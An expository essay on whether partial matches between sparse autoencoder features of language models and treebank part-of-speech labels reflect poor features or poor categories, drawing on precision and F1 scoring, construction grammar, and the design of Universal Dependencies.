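# Whether mismatch with treebank categories counts against sparse features or against the categories

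## Treebank labels, sparse features and what counts as a mismatch

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network that researchers use to analyze a language model's internal activity. For each token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, the language model computes long lists of numbers called activations. The SAE rewrites each list as a sum of a few components out of many thousands. These components are called sparse features, or "latents" in many papers, and researchers hope that single features will correspond to things a person can name, such as a city, a topic or a grammatical class. For grammar, researchers can compare features with the labels in existing treebanks, which are corpora in which every word and sentence is labeled grammatically under written guidelines. Features usually match those labels only in part, and people disagree about whether the mismatch counts against the features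 or against the treebank categories.

Suppose a feature fires on every attributive adjective, meaning one that stands before the noun it modifies, such as *old* in *the old wall*. It doesn't fire on predicative adjectives, such as *old* in *the wall is old*, but it does fire on *stone* in *the stone wall*, where treebanks label *stone* a noun. If we score the feature against the adjective tag, it misses some adjectives and includes some nouns, but it makes no errors if we score it against the description "word that modifies the noun after it". The mismatch could mean either that the feature is a poor adjective detector or that the adjective tag is a poor description of what the feature tracks.

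### What the labels record

The labels in this example come from Universal Dependencies (UD), a scheme for annotating grammar consistently across languages. Version 2.17, released in November 2025, held 339 treebanks in 186 languages, according to Universal Dependencies' *Download UD treebanks*. UD gives each word one of 17 part-of-speech tags, such as NOUN, VERB or ADJ, and links it to another word in the sentence by a named relation. The relations in *Universal Dependencies v2* (2020) include nsubj for a subject, obj for an object, amod for an adjective that modifies a noun, and compound. The entry for compound in Universal Dependencies' *Treebank Statistics* includes the sentence *I didn't want you to have her phone number* from GUM, an English treebank of mixed genres. Both *phone* and *number* are tagged NOUN, but *number* is the obj of *have*, while *phone* is a compound dependent of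 *number*.

Universal Dependencies (UD) has an explicit rule for *stone wall*. Its guideline for adjectives, *ADJ*, assigns ADJ to both attributive and predicative adjectives, but NOUN to a noun that forms a compound with the noun it modifies. The dependency relations also differ. UD's *compound* treats *phone book* as a compound, but labels *hot* in *hot dog* an amod, however fixed the expression has become. The modifiers in *old wall* and *stone wall* therefore get different parts of speech and different relations, and no single UD label covers both.

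Some treebanks, such as the older Penn Treebank of English, also group words into phrases and label them, so that *the old wall* and *the stone wall* are both noun phrases. These constituency labels apply to stretches of text, but a feature fires on single tokens, so anyone comparing the two must first decide which token stands for the phrase.

### How a sparse autoencoder gets its features

Researchers train an SAE on activations collected at one place in a language model. The activation on one token is a vector $h$ of $d$ numbers. An encoder turns $h$ into a code $z = f(h)$, which has one entry per feature and is much longer than $h$. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues, 2026) examines an SAE for Meta's LLaMA-3-8B in which $h$ has 4,096 numbers and $z$ has 131,072 entries. Each entry is zero or positive and measures how strongly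 its feature is active on the token. For each feature, the usual encoder takes a weighted sum of the numbers in $h$, adds a constant, and sets negative or weak results to zero.

A decoder then rebuilds the activation as $b + Dz$. Each column of the matrix $D$ is one feature's direction in activation space; the decoder multiplies every direction by the strength of its feature, adds up the results, and adds a fixed offset $b$. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, give a common form of the loss that training tries to make small:

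$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert h - (b + Dz)\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\Omega(z)\,\right]$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second, $\Omega(z)$, is a sparsity penalty, such as the sum of the entries of $z$, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the training tokens. The code has so much room that without the penalty, as *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the network could copy $h$ into the first entries of $z$ and leave the rest at zero, which would reconstruct $h$ well but give no insight. Many current SAEs also build sparsity into the encoder. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) uses two such designs: TopK, which keeps only the $k$ largest entries, and JumpReLU, which zeroes any entry below a threshold learned for each feature.

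This procedure uses no grammatical labels. Lamsiyah and colleagues accordingly treat the recovery of a specified structure as a separate matter from reconstruction and sparsity. Training favors a direction for the dictionary, the whole set of features that one SAE has learned, if it helps to rebuild many activations with few active entries. If the model adds much the same component to its activation on *old* and on *stone* when a noun is likely to follow, a single feature for that component may best meet this aim, whatever the tags are. If *old* is frequent enough, a feature for that one word can meet it too. Either outcome would worsen the match with ADJ without meaning that training had failed at its own objective.

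### Precision, recall and F1

To score a feature against a label, researchers first choose a threshold, often any activation above zero, and treat the feature as firing wherever it passes that threshold. They then count the hits (tokens with the label on which the feature fires), the false alarms (tokens without the label on which it fires) and the misses (tokens with the label on which it does not). Precision is the share of firings that are hits, and recall is the share of labelled tokens that the feature catches:

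$$P = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{false alarms}} \qquad R = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{misses}} \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only if both are high. Suppose a small corpus contains 100 ADJ tokens, 60 of them attributive, and 20 attributive nouns. The feature from the opening example fires only on the 60 attributive ADJ tokens and the 20 attributive nouns.

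| Tokens | Number | Feature fires | Against ADJ | Against "attributive modifier" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attributive adjectives (*the old wall*) | 60 | yes | hits | hits |
| Other adjectives (*the wall is old*) | 40 | no | misses | correctly left out |
| Attributive nouns (*the stone wall*) | 20 | yes | false alarms | hits |

The feature's precision against ADJ is 60/80 = 0.75, its recall is 60/100 = 0.60, and its F1 is 0.67. All three are 1.0 against the label "attributive modifier", although the model, the dictionary and the firings are the same.

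The proportions are invented but plausible. In GUM, 12,077 of the 16,637 adjectives (73 percent) have the relation amod, according to the ADJ counts in Universal Dependencies' *Treebank Statistics*. Most of the others are predicates or parts of coordinations. GUM also has 4,133 noun-noun compound links, about one for every three amod adjectives, although the two counts may come from different releases of the treebank. A feature that fired on exactly these two groups would have a precision of about 0.75 against ADJ, a recall of 0.73 and an F1 of 0.74. Many researchers would label it a decent but noisy adjective feature and so misidentify what it tracks.

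The perfect score deserves some suspicion, though, because "attributive modifier" is not a UD label. A researcher would have to build it by pooling amod adjectives with noun compounds, and would probably do so after looking at where the feature fires. Almost any feature can reach a high F1 against a label written to fit it. The F1 of 1.0 would be stronger evidence if there were independent reasons in English grammar for the label, or if the label still fit the feature on words and texts that weren't used to choose it.

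### Three kinds of mismatch

A mismatch occurs when no single feature or small group of features fires on all and only the tokens that carry a given label. There are three kinds of mismatch, and they need different remedies.

When one label is split across many features, each feature fires on only some of the label's tokens, so its precision can be high while its recall is low. For each UD tag in GUM, Bondielli and colleagues trained a probe, a classifier that predicts the tag from features, and ranked the features by their weight in it. They then counted how many top-ranked features were needed for 95 percent of the tag's tokens to activate at least one. NOUN needed 34 and ADJ about 81. Together the features do carry the information, since a classifier over the 498 features selected this way for all 17 tags reached an F1 of 0.85 on ADJ. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in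 Large Language Models* similarly reports that in the small model Pythia-70m, more features mark plural nouns than affect the verb's form when altered.

Pooling features is the obvious remedy, but it lowers precision. When Bondielli and colleagues counted a group of features as active if any one of them fired, average recall on a set of simple test sentences was 0.94, but average precision was only 0.19. Precision was low partly because some features respond to whatever token comes first in the sentence, which has little to do with word class.

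A feature that spans several labels catches most of the tokens of each, so it has high recall and low precision against any one of them. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied features of the model Gemma 2 2B that are active on more than a tenth of all tokens, and found a class of "meaningful-word" features whose activity is related to part of speech. ADJ covers only about 6 percent of the tokens in GUM, so a feature that active could hardly be confined to adjectives in ordinary text. Merging labels, for example into a class of content words, may restore the match. Less active features can also span several labels. Of the 498 features that Bondielli and colleagues selected, 12 percent served two or more tags.

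The *stone wall* feature cuts across labels. It covers some of ADJ and some of NOUN but not all of either, which lowers both precision and recall. Pooling it with other features will not remove the nouns, and merging the two tags will not help either, because the merged class would include every noun that modifies nothing. The tokens have to be divided differently, and in this case UD's relations come close to the right division, though its tags do not. Something similar may happen in LLaMA-3-8B, where the ADJ group often fires on nouns. Bondielli and colleagues explain this partly by attributive nouns, but these cannot explain all of it, since some ADJ features were already active in sentences like *There is a dog*, which contains neither an adjective nor a modifying noun.

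### Where the fault may lie

When a feature and a label disagree, the fault may lie in the dictionary, the model, the annotation scheme, the linguistic category, or more than one of these.

A mismatch can come from the SAE's dictionary even when the categories are real and the model represents them. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) describes small language models trained on strings from an artificial grammar, where the parts of speech are real by construction because the grammar generates the strings from them. The parts of speech also formed visible clusters in the models' activations. The best features of one SAE design, SpaDE, matched them with a perfect F1 of 1, but single features of two standard designs, ReLU and JumpReLU, scored lower. Neither the categories nor the models can explain that gap. A low score is harder to interpret in English, where the categories are not guaranteed to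 be real.

A fault in the model would mean that its activations do not carry the distinction, either at all or at the layer under study. This could happen with *stone wall* because of word order. An annotator sees the whole sentence, but a model such as LLaMA processes text from left to right and computes its activation on *stone* before it reaches *wall*. After *the stone*, the next word could also be *fell*. A feature on that token can at best reflect how likely a noun is to follow, so the clean split in the worked example is an idealisation.

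A mismatch can come from the annotation scheme, where some category boundaries are set by convention. According to Universal Dependencies (UD), some words that other schemes tag as adjectives are determiners or numerals in UD. A feature could therefore match one scheme's adjectives but not another's, even with the same SAE and model. A deeper problem is that the linguistic category itself may not correspond to a unit of the grammar that speakers or models have learned, even if annotators apply it faithfully.

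On one reading of the evidence, a good dictionary should contain general categories such as noun and adjective, so features that fail to match them are poor features. *Feature Hedging* (2025) starts from this expectation. It calls parts of speech a great test case for general concepts and uses Penn Treebank tags to check whether SAEs have learned them. The test is fairly gentle, because six of its seven tags cover small closed sets of words, such as determiners and personal pronouns, and none covers adjectives.

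On the other reading, a general discrete label was the wrong standard because grammar consists of constructions. These are learned pairings of form with meaning or function, and each can have its own class of fillers. This reading draws on construction grammar and on the usage-based view, which holds that speakers learn grammar from use and retain traces of particular words and contexts. *A Method for Learning Large-Scale Computational Construction Grammars from Semantically Annotated Corpora* (2026) applies this idea in a program that learns constructions and construction-specific categories together. English adjectives also give this reading some support. *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses the a-adjectives, words like *asleep* that occur as predicates (*the child is asleep*) but not before a noun (*the asleep child*). UD still tags them ADJ. A feature for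 attributive modifiers would miss these words and so lose recall against ADJ, but on this reading it would be correct to miss them.

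## Linguistic arguments for general and for construction-specific categories

Words don't carry visible marks of their class, so a linguist who calls *tall* an adjective has to give evidence, usually a list of the constructions in which the word can and cannot occur. American linguists of the mid-twentieth century called this procedure distributional analysis, and both sides of the dispute about categories still rely on it. They disagree about what follows when tests based on different constructions group the same words differently.

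### Testing for adjectives

William Croft, a linguist who compares grammar across languages, explains the procedure in a chapter of Fried and Nikiforidou's *Constructions in Sociocultural and Typological Variation* (2025). He starts from *Heather sang*, *Heather is tall*, *the tall woman* and *the woman that sang*. *Sang* carries tense and can be a predicate by itself, but *tall* needs a form of *be*. When they modify a noun, *tall* goes directly before it, while *sang* follows it and needs *that*. Using each word in the other's pattern gives *Heather talled* and *the sang woman*, which English speakers reject. Each test is a frame with a gap, such as *the __ woman*, and the analyst records which words fit.

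For adjectives, Croft lists four frames: modification of a noun, predication after *be*, comparative and superlative endings, and degree words such as *very*. *Tall* fits all four, but for each frame he also gives a word that doesn't fit, even though grammars usually call it an adjective. In the table, the row for *tall* and the four failures shown with an example are Croft's. The other cells follow ordinary judgments about standard English.

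| Word | Modification | Predication | Comparative ending | Degree word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *tall* | yes: *a tall tree* | yes: *that tree is tall* | yes: *taller* | yes: *very tall* |
| *alive* | no: *an alive insect* | yes | no | doubtful |
| *entire* | yes | no: *this chapter is entire* | no | no |
| *intelligent* | yes | yes | no: *intelligenter* | yes |
| *even* (of numbers) | yes | yes | no | no: *a very even number* |

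Each of the five words passes a different set of tests. If an adjective must pass every test, only *tall* qualifies. If one test is enough, the class is far too broad, because it includes the noun *stone*, which can modify another noun (*the stone wall*), and the adverb *soon*, which has a comparative form (*sooner*). Using only the modification test excludes *alive*, and using only the predication test excludes *entire*.

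Two of these failures are weak evidence against a general adjective class. *Intelligenter* is bad because English uses *more* with most longer adjectives, so *intelligent* would pass a comparative test that also allowed *more*. *A very even number* is bad because a whole number is either even or odd, but *a very even surface* is fine. The failures of *alive* and *entire* are harder to reconcile with a general class. *Living* and *complete* mean nearly the same as these words, yet *a living insect* and *this chapter is complete* are both acceptable. Speakers must have learned something about *alive* and *entire* in particular, or about small groups of words like them.

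Grammatical relations raise the same problem. Most English direct objects follow the verb without a preposition and can also become the subject of a passive, as in *Jack kissed Janet* and *Janet was kissed by Jack*. In *Jack weighs 160 pounds*, the phrase *160 pounds* passes the first test but fails the second, because nobody says *160 pounds is weighed by Jack*. Croft's example *This house was lived in by Claude Debussy* shows the reverse, since the passive is fine but *Claude Debussy lived this house* is not. Treating *lived in* as another kind of passive because it contains a preposition would split the passive into two constructions with different fillers, which rather supports Croft. He attributes the pattern to a tendency across languages for passive subjects to be things that the event affects in some way. A famous resident affects a house more than Jack affects 160 pounds by weighing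 that much.

The tests also don't carry over from one language to another. In Lao, the main language of Laos, the sentence for 'his buffalo is black' has no word for 'is' and follows the same pattern as 'three people died'. Lao does have a copula (a linking verb like *be*), but uses it with nouns, as in 'they were students'. The words for 'black' in 'black car' and 'bark' in 'barking dog' both come directly after the noun, with no equivalent of *that*. So the two tests that separate *tall* from *sang* in English don't separate 'black' from 'die' or 'bark' in Lao.

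A linguist could look for some other Lao construction that does separate them. Croft argues that similarity in meaning to English adjectives would then be guiding the search, and that the resulting category would only appear to rest on distributional facts. He quotes Joseph Greenberg, who founded the modern study of word order across languages. Greenberg wrote that if a formal definition of "noun" grouped words for 'boy' and 'house' in one language with words for 'eat' and 'drink' in another, linguists would reject the definition because of the meanings.

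### From conflicting tests to construction-specific categories

Croft bases his case on this disagreement among tests. An analyst who wants one adjective class has to decide which tests count, and in an exchange with the grammarian Bas Aarts, Croft argues that no a priori principle settles that choice. He thinks that in practice linguists keep the tests that give the class they expected, and either ignore the remaining facts or record the awkward words as exceptions. He calls this "methodological opportunism".

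He also argues that the usual practice is circular. In many theories, constructions are combinations of items from a small inventory of categories and relations. An adjective and a noun, for example, combine to form a modified noun phrase. But analysts identify adjectives by checking which words occur in that very construction, so they have to recognize the construction before they have the category it is supposedly built from.

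Radical Construction Grammar, Croft's theory, takes constructions as basic and derives categories from their slots. English, for example, has one category of words that can modify a noun, another of words that can follow *be*, and another of words that take *-er*. On this view, these categories overlap heavily but don't derive from a single adjective class. A full distributional analysis of a language is therefore what Croft calls "a gigantic many-to-many mapping" between constructions and the expressions that fill their slots.

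Croft explains why nouns, verbs and adjectives nevertheless seem real by combining what words mean with what speakers do with them. Speakers refer to things, predicate something of them, and modify a reference to narrow it down. Words can denote objects, actions or properties. Any combination is possible, but the prototypes are reference to objects, predication of actions and modification by properties. The other combinations generally take at least as many morphemes as these. *Sharp* needs no extra morpheme in *the sharp thorns*, but it needs *are* in *those thorns are sharp* and *-ness* in *sharpness*. On this account, the traditional parts of speech reflect a real tendency across languages, though no particular grammar has to contain them as units.

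Applying this to sparse features requires distinguishing whether a word can fill a slot from whether it is filling that slot in the sentence at hand, since a feature could track either. *Tall* can modify a noun, even in *that tree is tall*, where it modifies nothing. Croft's categories are sets of words that can fill a slot, whereas the attributive-modifier feature in the *stone wall* example responds to words that are filling one.

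Traditional grammar also recognizes attributive and predicative uses of a single adjective class, so a feature that fires only on attributive adjectives is compatible with a general class. The model may have another feature for the class itself. A feature that responded differently to *tall* and *alive* when both were predicates would be better evidence for Croft, because the two words then fill the same slot and differ in which other slots they could fill.

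### Defenses of general categories

Aarts leaves aside the merits of Radical Construction Grammar as a whole and defends distributional analysis, which he thinks is less flawed than Croft suggests. He sets out his own account in *Syntactic Gradience*, which Schallert (2008) reviews in detail in *Syntax*. Aarts starts with discrete word classes whose members can have more or fewer of the properties of the class. *Happy* can follow *be* and combine with *very*, while *utter* can do neither, so *happy* is the better adjective, although both are adjectives. Words can also share properties with a neighboring class. The English gerund has some properties of verbs and some of nouns, and *near* lies between adjectives and prepositions. But in any one sentence a word belongs to only one class, and the balance of its properties shows which. Aarts regards perfectly balanced cases as rare, presumably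 because speakers find them hard to process.

This proposal offers a response to the charge of opportunism, because an analyst can count all the tests instead of choosing among them. *Tall* passes all four tests in the table, *intelligent* three, *even* two and *entire* one. But the result depends on which tests are on the list. Comparative endings and degree words both require a property that comes in degrees, so *even* loses two points for what is arguably one fact about its meaning. If we merge them into a single test of gradability, *even* rises from two out of four to two out of three, and *intelligent* ties with *tall*. Schallert reports that Aarts himself asks which properties of a class are relevant and how they are related. Until someone answers that, analysts still have to choose which tests to count.

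Itkonen (2006) disputes the circularity charge in *Concerning (Radical) Construction Grammar*, where he argues that not every circle is vicious. On his account, a learner hears whole utterances and makes a first guess at their parts, including rough versions of "noun" and "verb". The learner then uses new utterances to infer sentence structures made of those parts. When the structures fit badly, the learner revises the categories, and the revised categories lead to better structures. Constructions and categories improve each other in a spiral, so neither has to come first. Itkonen thinks linguists work the same way, both within one language and when they compare languages.

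This seems right. If learners can adjust categories and constructions together, the fact that each helps to identify the other doesn't show that general categories are illegitimate. But it doesn't follow that learners arrive at general categories. The spiral could settle on one adjective class or on several overlapping ones, and the tests in the table still conflict.

Itkonen also asks how Croft identifies constructions, if they are the basic units. He complains that Croft's 2001 book on the theory refers readers to psychological research on categorization without discussing it. In his chapter in Fried and Nikiforidou, Croft answers briefly that speakers recognize a construction by its form together with its function, as they recognize members of other conceptual categories, and that some constructions have clearer boundaries than others. This answer is still far from a procedure, and it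 wouldn't settle a disagreement between two analysts about whether *the tall woman* and *the stone wall* contain one modification construction or two. Itkonen argues less convincingly that the theory must have infinitely many basic units, because constructions can contain other constructions. But a speaker could store a finite number of patterns and nest them without limit.

Another worry is that construction-specific categories multiply without end. Croft showed that distributional tests split the adjectives of Lango, a language of Uganda, into two classes, and split the Japanese words that might count as adjectives, nouns or nominal adjectives into six. He concluded that there is no principled place to stop. Reiner (2021), in *Comparative concepts are not a different kind of thing*, answers that the place to stop is when all the words in a class have the same distribution. Reiner accepts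 that the resulting classes may be very small and won't look like traditional parts of speech, but expects each to have more than one member, since it is hard to imagine every word having its own distribution.

The stopping rule is clear, but the number of possible profiles is less reassuring than Reiner suggests. Reiner allows three verdicts for a word in a construction: acceptable, excluded or doubtful. Thirteen constructions are enough to give $3^{13}$ possible profiles, or about 1.6 million, which is more than the number of words any speaker knows. Every word could therefore have a different profile. If words share profiles, as they often seem to, something about meaning or learning must be responsible.

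### Labels that serve every language

Martin Haspelmath's argument resembles Croft's but has a narrower target, the idea that every language draws its word classes, cases and so on from a pre-established list. In *Pre-established categories don't exist* (2007), he argues that linguists keep finding categories that no such list would have contained. Japanese has two adjective-like classes, one slightly closer to verbs and the other slightly closer to nouns. Godoberi, a language of the Caucasus, has a special case for the person who experiences something, used with only a handful of verbs. Hakha Lai, a Tibeto-Burman language, has a verb form that means 'do something before somebody else'.

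If no universal list of categories exists, many familiar disputes have no answer. One of Haspelmath's examples is whether *silver ring* is a phrase or a compound, and the same question arises for *stone wall*. No criteria for "compound" apply in all languages, so linguists who use different criteria reach different verdicts and can't prove each other wrong. They can still sensibly ask whether *silver ring* behaves more like other English compounds or other English phrases, but they should allow for a third category.

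Haspelmath's argument concerns the step from one language's categories to another's, and he doesn't deny that English has general categories. He says that children must acquire categories to use their language productively and that linguists need them to describe it. Croft goes further and rejects general word classes even within English. Haspelmath's argument allows that a model trained mostly on English could have a feature that fits an English adjective class well but a universal adjective label badly.

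Linguists who compare languages still need common terms. Haspelmath (2010), in *Comparative concepts and descriptive categories in crosslinguistic studies*, separates the categories of a particular language from "comparative concepts", which linguists invent for the purpose of comparison. For example, he defines a dative case as a marker whose functions include marking the recipient of verbs such as 'give' or 'sell', when the language marks the recipient differently from the thing given. The Russian Dative and, despite its name, the Finnish Allative fit this definition. The Nivkh Dative-Accusative doesn't, because it does not mark recipients of this kind. Haspelmath holds that comparative concepts have no psychological reality and can be more or less useful, but not true or false. If the tags of a scheme such as UD are concepts of this kind, we shouldn't expect a learner's internal categories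 to match them exactly.

Frederick Newmeyer argues, on the contrary, that comparison requires formal categories that hold across languages. He argues, among other things, that generalizations about languages concern forms as well as meanings, as in the claim that dative markers are at least as long as accusative markers. Haspelmath accepts this and includes formal terms such as "marker" in his definitions, but says that these terms don't depend on the categories of any one language. Newmeyer's direct reply, *On comparative concepts and descriptive categories* (2010), deals at length with semantic roles such as recipient, as Reiner notes. These roles are an obvious target for criticism, because any weakness in the notion of a recipient also weakens the definition of the dative. Haspelmath had conceded in his earlier article that meanings, too, differ from language to language, but answered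 that comparison requires only the ability to translate simple expressions such as 'my father's house'.

Reiner's main objection is more formal. Reiner treats a category as a set of properties and says that category $B$ instantiates category $A$ if $B$ has all the properties of $A$ and at least one more:

$$A \subsetneq B$$

By this definition, the Russian Dative instantiates Haspelmath's dative, since it has the defining property and others besides. Comparative concepts are then ordinary but very abstract categories, at the top of a hierarchy above the categories of particular languages. Within English, "word that can modify a noun" is likewise a general category, and narrower classes instantiate it, such as words that can modify a noun and also follow *be*. General and specific categories then don't compete, and a learner could have both. But the definition yields a general category wherever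 two classes share a property, so we can't use it to determine which of these categories any learner uses.

Baker (2010) gives the boldest defense of general categories, arguing in *Lexical categories and the nature of the grammar* that all languages have essentially the same division into nouns, verbs and adjectives. Baker adds that a language without one of the three is imaginable and could express roughly as much as existing languages. So if the division is universal, the need to communicate doesn't explain it, but some property of the human language faculty might. The claim depends on languages like Lao, where Baker's view requires a difference between 'black' and 'die' somewhere in the grammar. Croft would ask why that difference should count for more than all the constructions in which the two behave alike.

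### Frequency and particular words

Usage-based linguists think that how often people use a word or a construction shapes their grammatical knowledge, which none of the arguments so far depends on. Croft, in *Lineage-based linguistics*, traces this view to Ronald Langacker and Joan Bybee. Langacker thought that speakers store both general rules and specific cases that those rules cover. They can know the pattern of subject, verb and object and also have *I love you* in memory as a whole. In the generative grammar that Langacker opposed, a speaker who has the rule doesn't need to store the cases.

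Bybee's model of word forms relies even less on general rules. It stores particular words and links them by similarity of sound and meaning. The regular past tense is a set of links among *walked*, *talked*, *stalked* and thousands of others, with no separate rule. Smaller groups, such as *snuck*, *struck* and *strung*, form in the same way and can attract new members. Frequent use of a form strengthens the memory of it, and the number of different words in a pattern affects how readily speakers extend the pattern to new words. Bybee later proposed a similar model for syntax. In such models, a category consists of remembered uses, some more alike than others, so membership naturally comes in degrees.

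English once had the prohibition *Be not cruel* alongside *Don't jump*. Croft's chapter in Fried and Nikiforidou suggests that speakers used prohibitions with *be* much less often, so their memory of that form was weak, and *Don't be cruel* replaced it by analogy with the more common pattern. The new form is structurally odd because it puts two auxiliaries in a row, so similarity to a frequent pattern apparently mattered more than a consistent rule about auxiliaries.

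Usage-based grammar also allows for abstraction. Construction grammarians, notably Adele Goldberg, treat the ditransitive pattern (a subject and a verb followed by two objects, as in *She gave him a book*) as a unit with its own function, although it contains no fixed words. A usage-based linguist can therefore expect a learner to know both very general patterns and single phrases.

Itkonen is unimpressed by some of the evidence for this view. He points out that Langacker's early presentation of the usage-based model relied on a few made-up sentences, such as *Tom has an uncle, and Bill does too*, rather than records of actual use. This criticism doesn't apply to Bybee's work on frequency. However, frequency may affect how fast speakers retrieve a word without affecting its class. People presumably recognize *old* faster than *sylvan*, but both could still be full members of one adjective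 category. Frequency supports graded categories only if it changes how speakers use a word grammatically, as it may have done with *Be not cruel*.

Categories can be construction-specific without being graded, and graded without being construction-specific, though people often conflate the two claims. In a passage that Aarts quotes, Croft writes that categories defined by a slot in a construction have sharp boundaries "to the extent that there are sharp acceptability judgements". Speakers firmly reject *this chapter is entire*, so the set of words that can follow *be* may sharply exclude *entire*. Aarts's classes are general, yet their members differ in how typical they are. Graded activations would therefore not favor Croft over Aarts, and features that split by construction would not show that categories are graded.

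### New words and tests that agree

The exceptions in Croft's table are striking partly because the tests often agree. Most English words that can modify a noun as *tall* does can also follow *be*. Speakers rely on this agreement when they meet a new word. Someone who has only heard *a zorpy coat* will readily say *my coat is zorpier than yours* or *that's very zorpy*.

A learner who kept a separate, unconnected list of fillers for each slot couldn't do this, but one with a general adjective class could do it easily. One good clue would be enough to put *zorpy* in the class, and the learner could then use it in the other constructions. This is probably the best argument for general categories, since it concerns what speakers can do and doesn't depend on an analyst's choice of tests.

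It isn't decisive, because meaning can explain much of the same pattern. *Zorpy* seems to name a property that coats can have, and all four constructions suit words for properties. In *Grammatical alignments and the gradience of lexical categories*, Chaves explores the related idea that parts of speech and their distributions may result from how each language aligns meaning with semantic function. The tests would then agree wherever meaning and function line up, even without a primitive adjective class. Words whose distribution doesn't match their meaning are more informative. A learner who relied only on meaning would treat *alive* like *living* and say *an alive insect*, and so would one who relied only on a general class. English speakers usually avoid this mistake, so they must also know something more specific.

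### What each view predicts for sparse features

These linguists were writing about human languages and their speakers. Their theories don't specify how a neural network should encode a category, so the predictions in the table are inferences from their views. The predictions also assume a dictionary that recovers the model's own categories reasonably well.

| View | Features per category | Dependence on particular words | Activation | Transfer to new constructions |
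|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, discrete classes (Baker) | one feature or a small fixed group | low, for rare and common words alike | similar for all members | broad: a word learned in one construction activates the class feature in the others |
| General classes with gradience (Aarts) | one feature or a small group, with some overlap between neighboring classes | low, except for marginal members | stronger for *happy* than for *utter* | broad for typical members, weaker for marginal ones |
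| Construction-specific categories (Croft) | several overlapping features, for single slots or families of similar slots | mainly where distributions differ, as with *alive* and *entire* | possibly all-or-none within a slot | mostly to slots with a similar function |
| Usage-based networks (Bybee, Langacker, Goldberg) | many, from single words and phrases to broad patterns | high, especially for frequent words | graded by similarity and experience | gradual, and easier from patterns with many different fillers |

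The number of features is the easiest thing to measure but probably the least informative, because training for sparsity can split a category that the model treats as one. Transfer between constructions distinguishes the two views better, especially for new words and words like *alive*. If categories are general, a feature for the class should become active when a new word that the model has seen only as a modifier appears after *be*. On Croft's view, it should become active only to the extent that the two slots share a function or the word's meaning suits both. These predictions differ only in degree, since Croft expects neighboring slots to overlap.

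Given the overlap, it is unclear whether the constructionist prediction could ever turn out wrong. If a feature fires on part of the adjective class, a constructionist can say that it tracks one slot. If another feature fires on the whole class, the constructionist can say that several slots happen to share their fillers. With enough constructions to choose from, some slot or family of slots will fit almost any feature, just as a label written after the fact will.

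Cappelle (2024), in *Can Construction Grammar Be Proven Wrong?*, raises a general form of this problem by asking whether linguists could in principle show that a proposed construction does not exist. His case study is the abstract English pattern of verb, particle and object, as in *look up the word*. He finds that experiments can't verify this pattern, but he thinks sound linguistic reasoning still justifies believing in it. He also proposes a test for the theory as a whole. Construction grammar is built on pairings of form and function, so it would count against the theory if speakers had knowledge of pure form, with no function attached. This test doesn't directly address slot categories, and a model could have such knowledge while still having a separate category for each slot.

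Researchers can test the constructionist prediction on sparse features if they state it before seeing the results. They would name the construction, list words that can and cannot fill its slot, and say how the feature should respond to words that were not used to choose it. A single feature that fired equally on *tall*, *alive*, *entire* and *intelligent* wherever they occurred, and quickly extended to new adjectives whatever construction introduced them, would be strong evidence for a general class. Defenders of a general class also need to state their predictions in advance, because otherwise they can blame every mismatch on a poor feature dictionary.

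## What treebank annotation records

An annotator who tags *tall* as an adjective is following a manual, not siding with Baker against Croft. The manual's writers had to provide a label for every word in every text, including the words that linguists still argue about. Their rules were shaped by linguistic theory and the facts of usage, but also by the cost of annotation, software requirements and the wish to use the same labels for many languages.

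### What the designers of Universal Dependencies wanted

*Universal Dependencies* (de Marneffe, Manning and colleagues 2021), written by four of UD's designers, describes the scheme as a compromise among six aims. It should analyze each language reasonably well and bring out parallels between languages. It should be quick to annotate with consistently, and non-linguists should be able to understand it. Programs should be able to parse text into it accurately, and the results should help with tasks such as translation. The designers say that it is easy to improve UD on one of these aims but hard to do so without making it worse on the others. They compare the result to teaching children that English has eight parts of speech, which isn't really true but is close enough for most people.

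In some languages, ease of annotation affects the choice of label. Linguists disagree about whether Tagalog has subjects, but UD reserves nsubj for the phrase marked by *ang*. De Marneffe and colleagues justify this choice on the grounds that annotation must be easy and consistent. In Plains Cree, they find little or no evidence for distinguishing subject from object except by who does what to whom. They still propose nsubj and obj, again noting that annotators can apply the distinction consistently.

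The format forces other decisions. The annotation scheme's designers regard the three nouns in *a banana, an apple or an orange* as equals, but a dependency tree can't show this, so by convention the first noun is the head of the other two. A feature that treated all three alike would not match the tree, even though it would match the designers' view of the phrase.

Annotators also have to assign a single class to words that fall between two. The Swedish verb for 'could' never takes the infinitive marker *att*, the verb for 'liked' always does, and *började* 'began' can appear with or without it, which places it between auxiliaries and main verbs. De Marneffe and colleagues call assigning it to one class "a somewhat arbitrary choice" and accept that this distorts the facts a little. The choice also changes the structure of the whole tree, because the head of the Swedish sentence for 'she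 began to sing' is 'sing' if 'began' is an auxiliary and 'began' if it is a main verb.

Part-of-speech tags don't always record the same kind of fact about a word. Levshina (2023) points out that corpus tags classify words in context, so *play*, which can be a noun or a verb in the vocabulary of English, is one or the other in a particular sentence. UD follows this principle for *butter* in *You should butter your bread*, which it tags as VERB, but not for *healthy* in *the healthy*, which it tags as ADJ although the word functions as a noun. UD's designers argue that a tag would be uninformative if the word's function in the sentence already determined it. That makes sense in a scheme that also labels functions, but it means the tags don't consistently record either a word's role in the sentence or its usual class. A feature for the role would disagree with UD about *the healthy*, and a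 feature for the usual class would disagree about *butter*.

### One Penn tag, two UD tags

The Penn Treebank has a single tag, IN, for prepositions and subordinating conjunctions. Santorini (1990), in *Part-of-Speech Tagging Guidelines for the Penn Treebank Project*, explains that the merger loses nothing because readers can recover the distinction from what follows: a preposition comes before a noun phrase or another prepositional phrase, and a conjunction comes before a clause. Universal Dependencies uses the same criterion to assign two tags, ADP and SCONJ. Its English page *SCONJ* describes that tag as covering a subset of the uses of IN.

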